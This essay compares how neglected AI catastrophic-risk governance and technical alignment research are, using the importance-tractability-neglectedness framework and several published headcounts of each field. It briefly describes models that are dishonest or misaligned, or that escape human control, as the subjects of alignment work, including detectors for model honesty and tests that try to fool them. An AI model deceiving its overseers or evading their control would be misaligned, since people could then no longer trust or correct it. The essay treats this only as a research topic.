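# Which is more neglected: governance of catastrophic AI risk or technical alignment research?

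## The two kinds of work and the disagreement about them

People who want to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence mostly do one of two kinds of work. Some do technical alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they do not. Others work on catastrophic-risk governance, which includes research, advocacy, law-making and enforcement that aim to reduce this risk through rules and institutions. Since about 2020, they have disagreed about which area is more neglected, meaning which has fewer people and less money devoted to it.

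Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It could come from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, or from people who misuse systems that work as designed. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2024), in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, lists examples of misuse: extremists or states that create dangerous pathogens with AI's help, regimes whose surveillance makes them almost impossible to remove, and military uses that destabilise nuclear deterrence. Many familiar AI controversies, such as copyright in training data or bias in hiring software, fall outside the definition.

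Many more people work on capabilities, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. Their progress determines how much time is left for governance and alignment work.

### What people in each area do

Much of the technical work is experimental. *AI safety technical research career review* describes teams that work directly with machine-learning models to identify risks and develop ways to mitigate them. These teams include research leads and many software engineers. An engineer might train a detector on a model's internal activity to tell whether the model is being honest, then look for cases that fool the detector. An interpretability researcher tries to reverse-engineer a neural network to explain why it produced an output.

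Another common research topic is supervision. Companies train current chatbots partly by having people rate answers as good or bad, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated good. This stops working once the model's output is too long or too difficult for a person to judge. A researcher might test whether a second AI system can help the rater find an error planted in a large piece of code.

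Governance jobs are more varied, and many of them look like ordinary government jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the staff of congressional committees, who write much of the legislation, and civil servants at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls on AI chips. An official there might spend a month working out which chips a new rule should cover. Outside government, governance researchers at think tanks study and design policies, such as a rule requiring companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Advocates then try to get the policies adopted. Nathan Calvin did this kind of work as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worked on SB 1047, the California AI bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed.

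The two areas overlap. *Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical talent in AI governance, proposes that governance include technical research on data, computing power, models and deployment, and that governing institutions have more technical experts. People who evaluate models can be counted in either area. Tallies of "technical AI safety" usually include those who test models for dangerous capabilities, but Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, classified one well-known alignment group's evaluation work as governance because he thought it provided more time to solve the technical problem but did not directly solve it.

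### Who makes the comparison

Donors, funders and people choosing a career all face this decision. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning at length, weighed technical research against policy in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) before he picked organisations to support. Foundations and governments make the same decision on a larger scale when they divide a budget. Someone choosing a career commits several years of work, perhaps including a degree that is of little use in the other field.

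These people can reasonably reach different answers from the same facts. A donor can move money to whichever area looks more neglected. An engineer who would be miserable in Washington can't switch to governance so easily, and 80,000 Hours advises readers in both of its career reviews to think hard about personal fit. A finding that governance is short of people would therefore be only one factor in her choice. The comparison is most useful to someone who could do either job tolerably well, or who is contributing money rather than time.

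### The two claims

Supporters of alignment research point out that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers, by about 300 to one in Aschenbrenner's rough estimate. AI policy, by contrast, looks busy. Ethicists study bias, companies employ policy staff, and defence officials plan for autonomous weapons. In the US Congress, according to 80,000 Hours, the Senate Judiciary Committee takes up deepfakes and algorithmic bias, a House subcommittee works mainly on copyright and patents, and the Armed Services Committees oversee military AI. Someone who compares all this activity with the small number of people working on keeping very capable systems under control may well conclude that alignment is the area that needs help.

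Those who consider governance more neglected reply that most of this policy work has nothing to do with catastrophe. 80,000 Hours warns prospective government staff that most of their colleagues will not prioritise AI safety. Company policy teams may even be counterproductive. Dickens writes in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (September 2025) that AI companies mostly use their policy spending to oppose safety regulation. There may be fewer people working on policy than on alignment research once copyright lawyers, procurement officials and industry lobbyists are excluded.

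Both claims could be true. The first compares alignment with capabilities, and a field can be tiny next to the AI industry but still larger than catastrophic-risk governance. Using the first claim to rank alignment against governance is misleading because the two fields are then counted by different criteria. The alignment count includes only people who work on a particular goal, while the policy count includes anyone whose subject is AI. Counting both by subject would add every engineer who makes a commercial model more reliable to the technical side. Counting both by goal would remove most of the ethicists and defence officials from the policy side. Both methods are consistent, but only counting by goal is informative about catastrophic risk.

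Some people reject the goal itself. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment* presents the argument that there is no shortage of alignment research and that its focus on hypothetical future systems misses harms AI already causes. A reader who shares this view would consider alignment crowded, and probably catastrophic-risk governance too. Counting the people in each field can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which harms to work on.

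### How the argument developed, 2020 to 2025

In 2020 Allan Dafoe, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, called AI governance a new and relatively neglected field. He gave no count and did not say what he was comparing it with. He mainly argued for investing in the field, and did not present technical safety as its rival. He argued that if governments and companies manage the competition between developers, developers feel less pressure to cut corners and the burden on safety research falls. Technical work can also help governance, since better methods of verification could make international coordination easier.

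Dafoe also guessed in his essay that around 80% of the value of governance research lies outside the research itself, in trained people, credibility and connections to future decision-makers. If that is roughly right, counting published papers misses most of what the field has built, and counting people is a better measure. He also argued for a broad view of how AI could lead to existential catastrophe (extinction, or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential). Besides superintelligent systems that escape control, he included AI that undermines nuclear deterrence and AI that entrenches authoritarian rule. This broad view complicates the claim that governance is neglected, because if nuclear stability is part of the subject, some of those defence officials have already been working on it.

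By 2022 people on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were making the stronger claim that governance was more neglected than technical work. They argued roughly that AI companies race because each expects a rival to get there first, and that the companies have no dependable way to put even good alignment findings into practice. They saw both as coordination problems, which governance has to solve. This is a decent argument that governance matters, but it doesn't address how many people were already working on it.

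Aschenbrenner took the alignment side in 2023. He cited someone else's estimate of the number of full-time technical safety researchers, which he thought generous, and guessed the size of the whole machine-learning field from attendance at one large conference. After reviewing the main research programmes, he concluded that hardly anyone was working on the central difficulty, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. He was comparing alignment with capabilities research, and did not claim that governance had more people. One commenter accepted most of his picture but concluded that alignment might be unsolvable and that people worried about extinction should put their effort into slowing AI down.

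Meanwhile, the field of AI governance was maturing. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, November 2023) reviewed the literature on problems, options and proposals, and reported that a community devoted to governing advanced AI had become established.

The governance side was more vocal in 2024. In June, the pseudonymous writer sammyboiz (2024) argued in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good per dollar or hour) put too much into alignment and too little into advocacy. The post argues that much alignment research also advances capabilities, that outsiders lack access to the best models, and that companies may ignore safeguards that slow them down, but it gives no headcount for either field. The first reason would affect a headcount, since research that speeds up AI as much as it makes AI safer should not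 count as a full unit of safety work. The other two concern how much good an alignment researcher can do, regardless of how many there are.

In August 80,000 Hours moved AI governance above technical safety research in its ranking of careers. Its reasons included that governance was still the less developed field and that industry was visibly pushing back against policies to reduce risk. It also cited a large increase in governance jobs, which means that newcomers can find work but also that the field is filling up.

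Dickens also favored policy in November 2024, and supported this with a rough model. In his model, an alignment donation is like a vote because it changes the outcome only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both figures, which left some chance that a donation would make a difference, but policy still came out about three times as cost-effective. He said that the numbers were made up and that he had chosen policy before building the model. The ranking reverses if alignment has close to an even chance of being solved without government intervention. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and only a little on how many people work on it.

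The best case for alignment in 2025 came from someone working in policy. Fox (2025), an employee of a Berlin think tank, argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that there was little chance of passing serious safety rules while the public ignored the issue. He concluded that governments should fund alignment research, which costs little and offends few voters. He put world spending on alignment below $400 million a year. For this ceiling, he took another writer's estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and left a generous margin. He compared the result with the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists put into AI start-ups in 2024. As with Aschenbrenner, the comparison is with the AI industry, and there is no matching figure for governance. Fox's plan would also require governance work, because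 somebody has to persuade governments to fund the research.

A month later, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* (2025) made the governance case on LessWrong again. Its evidence included a campaign in which the advocacy group ControlAI sent unsolicited messages to British parliamentarians, obtained 60 meetings and collected 20 signatures on a statement about extinction risk. This suggests that advocacy was easier than many had assumed, but it doesn't show that advocacy was scarce. Counts are unusual in this debate, but a commenter sorted a sample of the forum's AI posts and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance, with another 12% doubtful. The original poster went through the same list by title and got 12 to 15%. Forum posts are a poor measure of effort, but the two results differed by more than a factor of two purely because the two people disagreed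 about what counts as governance.

Dickens's September 2025 report, commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, states the governance view most plainly. He focused on policy advocacy because he considered it much more neglected than technical research, and he repeated the judgement later that year in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. He reasoned that companies pay for a good deal of safety research and that philanthropists also favour the technical side. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, likewise describes philanthropists' efforts as unusually focused on technical issues. But Dickens also says that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into each area. So although he may well be right that governance is more neglected, he doesn't establish whether it has half as many people as technical research or a twentieth as many.

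None of these writers counted both areas by one rule. A sound comparison would go through the following steps:

1. Choose a measure of neglectedness.
2. Count the people in each area.
3. Discount work that does not target catastrophic risk, with the same test for technical and policy work.
4. Allow for organised opposition, such as industry lobbying.
5. Forecast the effort that each area will attract anyway.
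6. Ask what a low count says about the value of one more person or dollar.

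## Choosing a measure of neglectedness

Effective altruists took the word "neglectedness" from a framework for comparing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, usually called ITN. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits it to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who developed it around 2013. He was choosing causes for a GiveWell project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

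Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014) explained how he compared policy causes such as climate change, software patents and labour mobility. Importance meant the humanitarian benefit of a policy victory, and tractability meant the prospects of winning one. He called the third factor crowdedness, and judged it by how much of the existing advocacy pushed for goals similar to his own. By this measure, a lobbyist who works on AI and copyright would not make catastrophic-risk governance more crowded.

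Karnofsky also noted that an area can be crowded in one way and nearly empty in another. It may get a lot of public attention or interest-group money and still get very little from philanthropists. His example was a policy area with plenty of academic research but little think-tank work. He said he could judge each of the three factors only roughly.

### The formula

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave the framework a mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it. He defined the factors so that they multiply:

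- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

"% of the problem solved" is in the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels the same way between the second and third factors. This leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which economists would call the marginal value of that person or dollar.

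Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 1,000 units of good, that a 1% increase in staff solves another 0.1% of it, and that 200 people already work on it. One more person is a 0.5% increase, so her marginal value is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 50 units. The first two numbers are hard to estimate, but the third is just one divided by the headcount. In a talk about the framework, Cotton-Barratt (2016) conceded that the factorisation is "mathematically trivial", since he had only inserted terms that cancel. He defended it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

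Tractability needed the most work. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively, then redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. Its current guide, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, converts each factor into a score in which two points represent a tenfold difference. An area with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 gets 6. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

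80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the total scores differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100, and treats a difference of 3 points or less, a factor of about 30, as a close call. If one area has five times as many people as the other, their neglectedness scores differ by 1.4 points. Even if technical research had twenty times as many people as governance, the difference would be 2.6 points, which is still a close call unless importance or tractability also favours governance.

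### Logarithmic returns

A low headcount is a good sign because of diminishing returns: people take the best opportunities first, so each newcomer tends to achieve less than the one before. To get from there to a number, one has to assume how fast returns diminish. The usual assumption is that they are logarithmic. If R is the resources in an area and k is a constant for that area, then

progress = k × ln R

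where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from R to 2R adds k × ln 2, whatever R was to begin with, so every doubling brings the same amount of progress. The value of one more unit is the slope of the curve:

marginal value = k / R

If two equally important areas have the same k, but one has 100 people and the other has 500, one more person adds k/100 to the first or k/500 to the second, and so does five times as much good in the smaller area. The advantage shrinks for anyone who can add many people at once. A foundation that pays for 100 new staff in the smaller area takes it from 100 people to 200, which adds k × ln 2, or 0.69k. The same grant takes the larger area from 500 to 600 and adds 0.18k. The grant still does more good in the smaller area, but only 3.8 times as much, because the earlier recruits make the area more crowded for the later ones.

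In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposes this logarithmic curve as a rough law for returns in any area made up of many different problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the same claim about science in 1978, and a chapter in a later collection of his work is titled *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009). Rescher based his claim on the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, which is the pattern a logarithmic curve would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that US drug approvals have also stayed roughly steady despite exponentially growing budgets, though he allows that other causes may contribute.

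His companion essay offers an explanation for logarithmic returns. Suppose that a field has 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten take one person-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. The first batch takes 10 person-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Each batch does as much good as the previous one but takes ten times the work, so returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt also tried a simple model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which people work on all of them in parallel. As effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, whereas under the logarithmic rule it would fall to a fifth. On that model, the fivefold advantage in the example of 100 and 500 people would be closer to fourfold.

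Alignment may be more like one big problem of unknown difficulty than many small problems. The same curve can still apply, as an average over the possible levels of difficulty. If someone thinks the solution is equally likely to take 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, 2,000 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 8,000, they should expect each doubling of total work across those ranges to add about the same chance of success.

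Cotton-Barratt's data support the rule reasonably well for research but less well for governance, because they come from science, manufacturing and household living standards, none of which involve passing laws. He also expects the rule to break down at the very start and very end of a field's development.

### What goes into k

The example of 100 and 500 people used the same k for both areas, and most of the disagreement is about whether k is the same. The constant reflects everything about an area except its size and importance. It is low if the problem is very hard, if nobody has a good plan, if new researchers can't find anyone to supervise them, or if officials won't take meetings. If the larger area's k is more than five times the smaller one's, the larger area is the better choice despite its size. Dickens's 2024 preference for policy, for example, was mostly based on a view about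 k for alignment.

The headcount also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that a motivated person can exploit this. Suppose 500 people work on governance, split evenly across five specialities. Each speciality looks five times as neglected as governance as a whole, but if the specialities matter equally, solving one also does only a fifth of the good, so the two changes cancel. The comparison misleads only when it combines the importance of all of governance with the headcount of one speciality. Someone could easily do this by accident, for instance by comparing the few dozen people who might work on verifying an international AI treaty with everyone in technical alignment.

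Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that people exaggerate how much problems differ in tractability. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling would bring only a 1% chance, so reaching 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks most problems that have a solution are easier than that. For example, he expects that 1,000 times the present effort would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy are rare. Kwa therefore concludes that most problems lie within a factor of ten of the baseline on either side. This is a 100-fold range,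 while the solvability scale that 80,000 Hours uses covers a factor of 10,000.

Kwa's argument has three assumptions: returns are roughly logarithmic, the problem can be solved in principle, and somebody has a plan for solving it. He points out that nobody works on teleportation because it fails the third assumption and perhaps the second. Commenters on his post raised doubts about both areas of AI work. One calculated that twenty people working half-time on alignment for five years would already have spent 100,000 hours on it, and took the lack of consensus on a solution as evidence that the problem is unusually hard. Another cited a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, saw no promising approach to the core problem. If the institute is right, Kwa's argument may not apply to alignment.

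A commenter raised a different doubt about governance, quoting Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI governance as a grantmaker, as saying that almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. Kwa's range, from a 1% chance per doubling to near certainty, excludes work that does nothing on average or makes matters worse. Someone else objected that a very low headcount may itself be a sign of trouble. He had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and found no organisation to give to.

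Even if Kwa is right, tractability can still differ between problems by a factor of 100. His conclusion is useful for comparing AI risk with a cause that has 10,000 times as many people working on it, because tractability is then unlikely to make up the difference. It is much less useful for comparing alignment with governance. If one has five times as many people as the other, a difference in tractability well within Kwa's range could cancel or reverse the smaller field's advantage.

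### Crowdedness and leverage

Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness" because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it ought to get more resources, not that it has few. A donor who funds governance because only 300 people work on it has a reason, but if she means that governance gets less than it deserves, she is only restating her conclusion. An area can also be neglected in one sense and not the other. One with twenty people and nothing useful left to do has few resources but doesn't need more, while one with 5,000 people may still need ten times as many. "Crowdedness" avoids this ambiguity because it refers only to the quantity of resources, but "neglectedness" is still the more common word.

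A more basic objection to using neglectedness is that a small amount of existing work is a reason to favour an area only if returns diminish (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022, *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*). If returns are linear, the next person does the same amount of good whether 100 or 500 others already work in the area. The ITN formula still gives the right total in this case, but only because tractability rises as people join, by exactly enough to cancel the fall in neglectedness.

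They propose replacing neglectedness with leverage, which compares progress at the current margin with average progress over the whole problem. If W is the total work that a full solution takes, the average unit of work solves 100%/W of the problem, and

progress from one more unit = (100% / W) × leverage

Suppose that alignment takes 10,000 person-years in all, so that the average person-year solves 0.01% of it. If the next person-year would solve 0.05%, leverage is 5. Under linear returns it is always 1. Leverage above 1 means that easier-than-average work remains, and this can be true of an area with ten people or with ten thousand. (Kwa, in a footnote, uses "leverage" for something else, the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves.)

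Leverage is closer to what a donor or a job-seeker wants to know. But measuring it requires estimating the total work a solution would take, and nobody has a good estimate for alignment. Dickens says he made up his figure of $100 billion. People can at least try to count who works in each area, which is probably why headcounts are still used despite their faults.

### Which yardstick for which decision

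Someone who settles for counting resources still has to decide which resources to count, where and over what period, and what to compare them with. The following table applies several measures to the same two areas, using invented figures.

| Yardstick | Technical research | Governance | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 600 | 300 | Governance |
| Spending per year | $300 million | $60 million | Governance |
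| Person-years so far | 3,000 | 1,000 | Governance |
| Person-years expected by 2036 | 12,000 | 12,000 | Neither |
| Workers per person on the opposing side | 1 to 50 | 1 to 4 | Technical research |
| Share of the necessary work already done | 5% | 25% | Technical research |
| People today in one mid-sized country | 40 | 60 | Technical research |

#### People or money

In the table, technical research has twice as many people as governance but five times as much money, because each person costs more. There could be a similar gap in reality, since an alignment researcher may need expensive computing power, while a think-tank analyst mostly needs a salary. The scoring table that 80,000 Hours uses counts one full-time worker as $100,000 a year. When staff and spending give different scores for an area, 80,000 Hours uses the lower score, reasoning that it reflects where most of the resources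 are.

The number of people working in each field is the better measure for someone choosing a career, who will compete with them for jobs, supervision and good untried ideas. A donor should look first at money, and also at how other donors will react. *It's harder to favor a specific cause in more efficient charitable markets* (2014) describes how flexible funders can undo a targeted gift. Suppose a foundation plans to cover a governance group's $1 million shortfall, and a smaller donor gives the group $200,000. The foundation may then give only $800,000 and spend the other $200,000 on alignment. The smaller donor's gift would then have increased spending on alignment instead of governance. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to the effect of one gift in an area with large, attentive funders. The donor also needs to know which projects those funders will not support.

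#### Today, so far, or in total

For research, R in the formula should strictly be all the work done so far, because past work used up the easy problems. Today's headcount is a fair substitute if both fields have grown at similar rates for a similar time, but it is misleading if one field is much younger. A field that has had 100 people for ten years has 1,000 person-years of work behind it, while one that grew quickly to 100 people two years ago may have little more than 200, even though their headcounts are equal.

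For advocacy, recent effort probably matters more than the historical total, because campaigners whose bill is vetoed keep their contacts and their draft but have to win the votes again. An alignment result from 2020, by contrast, is still available to anyone who wants to build on it.

The total effort expected by some future date matters most to a student who won't finish training for five years and to funders deciding whether to start a programme early. 80,000 Hours admits it has no general method for including future effort, but suggests at least considering whether resources are growing or shrinking.

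#### Compared with what

Someone dividing a budget or choosing a career between the two areas needs to compare them with each other. The table's ratios of 1 to 50 and 1 to 4, which compare each area with its opponents, suit different decisions. A campaign manager who needs votes for a bill has to know how many lobbyists are working against her, but can ignore the number of alignment researchers. A government that wants safety research to keep pace with more powerful systems may care about the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff. A newcomer can't tell from either ratio where she would do more good, because technical research could be badly outnumbered by its opponents and she could still do more good in governance.

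Comparing effort with what the problem needs is most suitable for whoever decides the total effort. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, how much the world should spend on an area altogether, from marginal priority, how valuable a little extra spending would be now. He recommends absolute priority for discussions of what society should do, and marginal priority for individuals and small groups. In the invented table, a government would find technical research much further from completion and might reasonably plan to spend most of its money there over the coming decades. A graduate deciding where to apply this year could still do more good in governance.

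#### The world or one country

An alignment method that works in London also works in San Francisco, so it usually makes sense to count technical researchers worldwide. Much governance work is local, because legislators listen mainly to their own citizens, and a British adviser who understands Whitehall can't simply fill a vacancy in a US Senate office. An advocate or foundation focused on one government should therefore count the people who work on that government.

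A low national count can mislead, because k also varies between countries. Three people working on catastrophic-risk governance in a country with no major AI developer may have little to influence. Karnofsky concentrated on US policy partly because his team knew it best, and partly because the United States was the largest economy and the most powerful country, so changing its policy could do more good. By the same reasoning, the hundredth person in Washington may do more good than the fourth in a capital whose rules no leading developer has to follow.

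## Counting the people in each area

The most detailed counts of both areas come from Stephen McAleese, who listed the organisations in each and estimated how many people work at every one. In 2022 he estimated about 300 people in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), he estimated about 600 and 500. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job count as one person.

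By these figures, technical research had three times as many people as governance in 2022 but only 1.2 times as many in 2025. On the 80,000 Hours scale, that makes governance more neglected by about one point in 2022 and by less than a fifth of a point in 2025. The newer count is therefore much weaker evidence that governance is more neglected. But the two counts were made using different rules, and both have large gaps.

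### How McAleese counted

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and went through their websites himself. He checked team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety. For companies such as Google DeepMind, he started from their published research agendas and counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability.

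The largest entries on the technical list are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, with 31. More than half of the entries have five people or fewer. On the non-technical list, the European AI Office has 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has 40.

"Non-technical" isn't quite the same as governance. The list includes 15 people at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and 20 at Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress. Of its 489 FTEs, 223 are at organisations that McAleese labels "governance", 161 at "research" organisations and 79 at "advocacy" organisations.

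He changed the totals after readers found mistakes, so two versions are in circulation:

| Count | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| September 2025, first version | 620 at 68 organisations | 489 at 45 organisations | 1.3 |
| September 2025, corrected | 604 at 67 organisations | 500 at 49 organisations | 1.2 |

### How much of the change is real

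Some of the change between 2022 and 2025 comes from different counting rules. In 2022 McAleese set out to count researchers, though he used the word loosely. In 2025 he also counted advocates, such as 10 people at the Future of Life Institute. The 2022 technical count had a row for about 80 people outside the listed organisations, including independent researchers, academics and trainees, whom he found by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The non-technical count had a similar row of about 10. The 2025 lists have no such rows. Without them, the 2022 figures would have been about 220 technical and 90 non-technical, a ratio of 2.4.

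McAleese also gave some of the same organisations much higher numbers in 2025. In 2022, after readers objected to his first estimates, he put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, at about 4 people, and in 2025 he put it at 25. Someone who works there replied that only about a quarter of that number, roughly six people, work on the governance of very powerful AI. Most of the apparent growth at this centre therefore comes from a change in what McAleese counted.

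The organisations in the 2025 lists that were founded by 2022 have 386 technical FTEs and 294 non-technical ones, a ratio of 1.3. This suggests that the ratio has hardly changed since 2022, but the calculation assumes that each organisation already had its 2025 staff then, which overstates both totals. McAleese made the same assumption in his graphs of the field's growth, where Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. The graph shows about 50 people doing this research in 2015, but one reader who knew the field then remembered at most 30 anywhere, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

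The opposite assumption is that the 2022 count was right and that no existing organisation has grown since. Organisations founded since then employ 243 technical and 195 non-technical FTEs. Adding these to the 2022 figures, and subtracting 25 technical FTEs at groups that closed, gives 518 technical and 295 non-technical FTEs, a ratio of 1.8.

Governance certainly grew. The 195 FTEs at new organisations are almost twice the non-technical count for 2022, and they include staff at government bodies that did not exist then. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar also rose from 45 to over 300, although anyone can choose that label, and it covers every kind of AI governance. The ratio probably fell, but by less than the apparent drop from 3 to 1.2.

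The technical total has a similar problem. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 620. The field may have grown faster than he expected, or he may have missed people in 2022. He included more organisations the second time, so at least part of the difference comes from better searching.

One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years always rose when he revised them. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had under 50 people in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that to over 100. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and calculated that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100% too low. That correction is probably too large, because some of the increase came from applying organisations' present staff numbers to years when they were smaller, which McAleese gave as one of his two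 explanations.

### Errors in the 2025 lists

Readers found many specific errors, and some of them matter much more than others.

The largest group missing from McAleese's count is probably academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said such academics were common in technical research, his own area, and expected the same to be true elsewhere. Another reader pointed to a large social-science literature on governing AI to prevent catastrophe. McAleese accepted the criticism and gave the example of a researcher who divides her time between testing language models on standard benchmarks and developing alignment methods. His count would omit her entirely, and such omissions make his totals for both technical research and governance too low.

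The technical list also has too few Chinese groups. It includes a 10-person group at Peking University, but the CHAI researcher named a Beijing institute for AI safety and "superalignment" (the alignment of systems more capable than people) that McAleese had missed. The non-technical list already includes 15 FTEs across the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association, so adding the missing groups would mostly raise the technical total.

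Estimates for single organisations can be far off too. McAleese estimated that CHAI had 10 people, but one of its own researchers thought 18 was closer. He put Google DeepMind's technical safety staff at 30, while another reader believed the team had more than 40. Both errors make the technical total too low. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, made the total too high because it appeared twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese replaced the two entries with one entry of 30.

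Among AI companies, the technical list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but the non-technical list has only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with 10 people each. Adding Anthropic's policy staff would raise the non-technical total if they work on catastrophic risk. On the technical side, counting only full-time safety teams leaves out engineers who spend part of their week on safety, and McAleese acknowledges there could be many of them.

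Institutes with broad interests inflate the non-technical total. The Leverhulme employee suspected that the count for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body listed with 15 people, was inflated in the same way as the count for his own centre.

Counting evaluators as technical or governance staff can change which area is larger. McAleese lists 100 FTEs under "evals", all on the technical side: 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. Aschenbrenner would have called at least some of this work governance. If all 100 were counted as governance, that area would have more people than technical research.

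The following table shows what each change does to the corrected 2025 figures.

| Change | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Raise CHAI to 18 and Google DeepMind to 40 | 622 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Count a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre | 604 | 481 | 1.3 |
| Add people outside organisations, as in 2022 (80 and 10) | 684 | 510 | 1.3 |
| Assume the technical total is 50 to 100% too low | 906 to 1,208 | 500 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
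| Move evaluators to governance | 504 | 600 | 0.8 |

Errors about single organisations barely affect the ratio. It depends far more on how many academics the lists miss and where the boundary between the two areas is drawn, and better estimates for the organisations already listed would not help with either. The fifth row is one-sided because it assumes that the governance list is complete. If both lists miss the same proportion of people, the ratio stays at 1.2.

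### Other estimates

80,000 Hours' own estimate, from January 2023, shows how much the choice of source matters. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) counted time spent directly on reducing existential risk. He left out people still training for the work, engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose, and efforts that might reduce the risk indirectly, such as preventing war between great powers.

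Hilton then applied these rules to three sources: AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field; an estimate by Gavin Leech, which Hilton adapted to include a share of relevant academic work; and McAleese's 2022 list, with slightly different categories. The ranges in brackets are Hilton's 90% confidence intervals.

| Source | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
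| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 1.3 |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 5.8 |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 2.9 |

Hilton combined the three estimates by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which gives one very high figure less influence than an ordinary average would. He rounded the result to 400 people, about three quarters of them in technical research.

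All three estimates cover roughly the same period and use the same definitions, yet their ratios range from 1.3 to 5.8, a wider range than the whole change in McAleese's figures between 2022 and 2025. The source that allows most fully for academics has the highest technical figure but an unremarkable governance figure. This suggests that leaving out academics misses more technical researchers than governance researchers, although a single rough estimate is weak evidence. Hilton's final ratio agrees with McAleese's 2022 ratio, but Hilton used McAleese's list, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

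Before this revision, 80,000 Hours had put the total at 300, with two thirds doing technical work. The ratio rose from 2 to 3 because the estimate improved, and Hilton said the field itself had not noticeably changed. He spent about two days on the revision and thought more time would not affect anyone's decision, because 300 and 400 are both tiny for a problem of this size. That is reasonable for someone comparing AI risk with climate change, but less so for someone choosing between alignment and governance, who needs the split more than the total.

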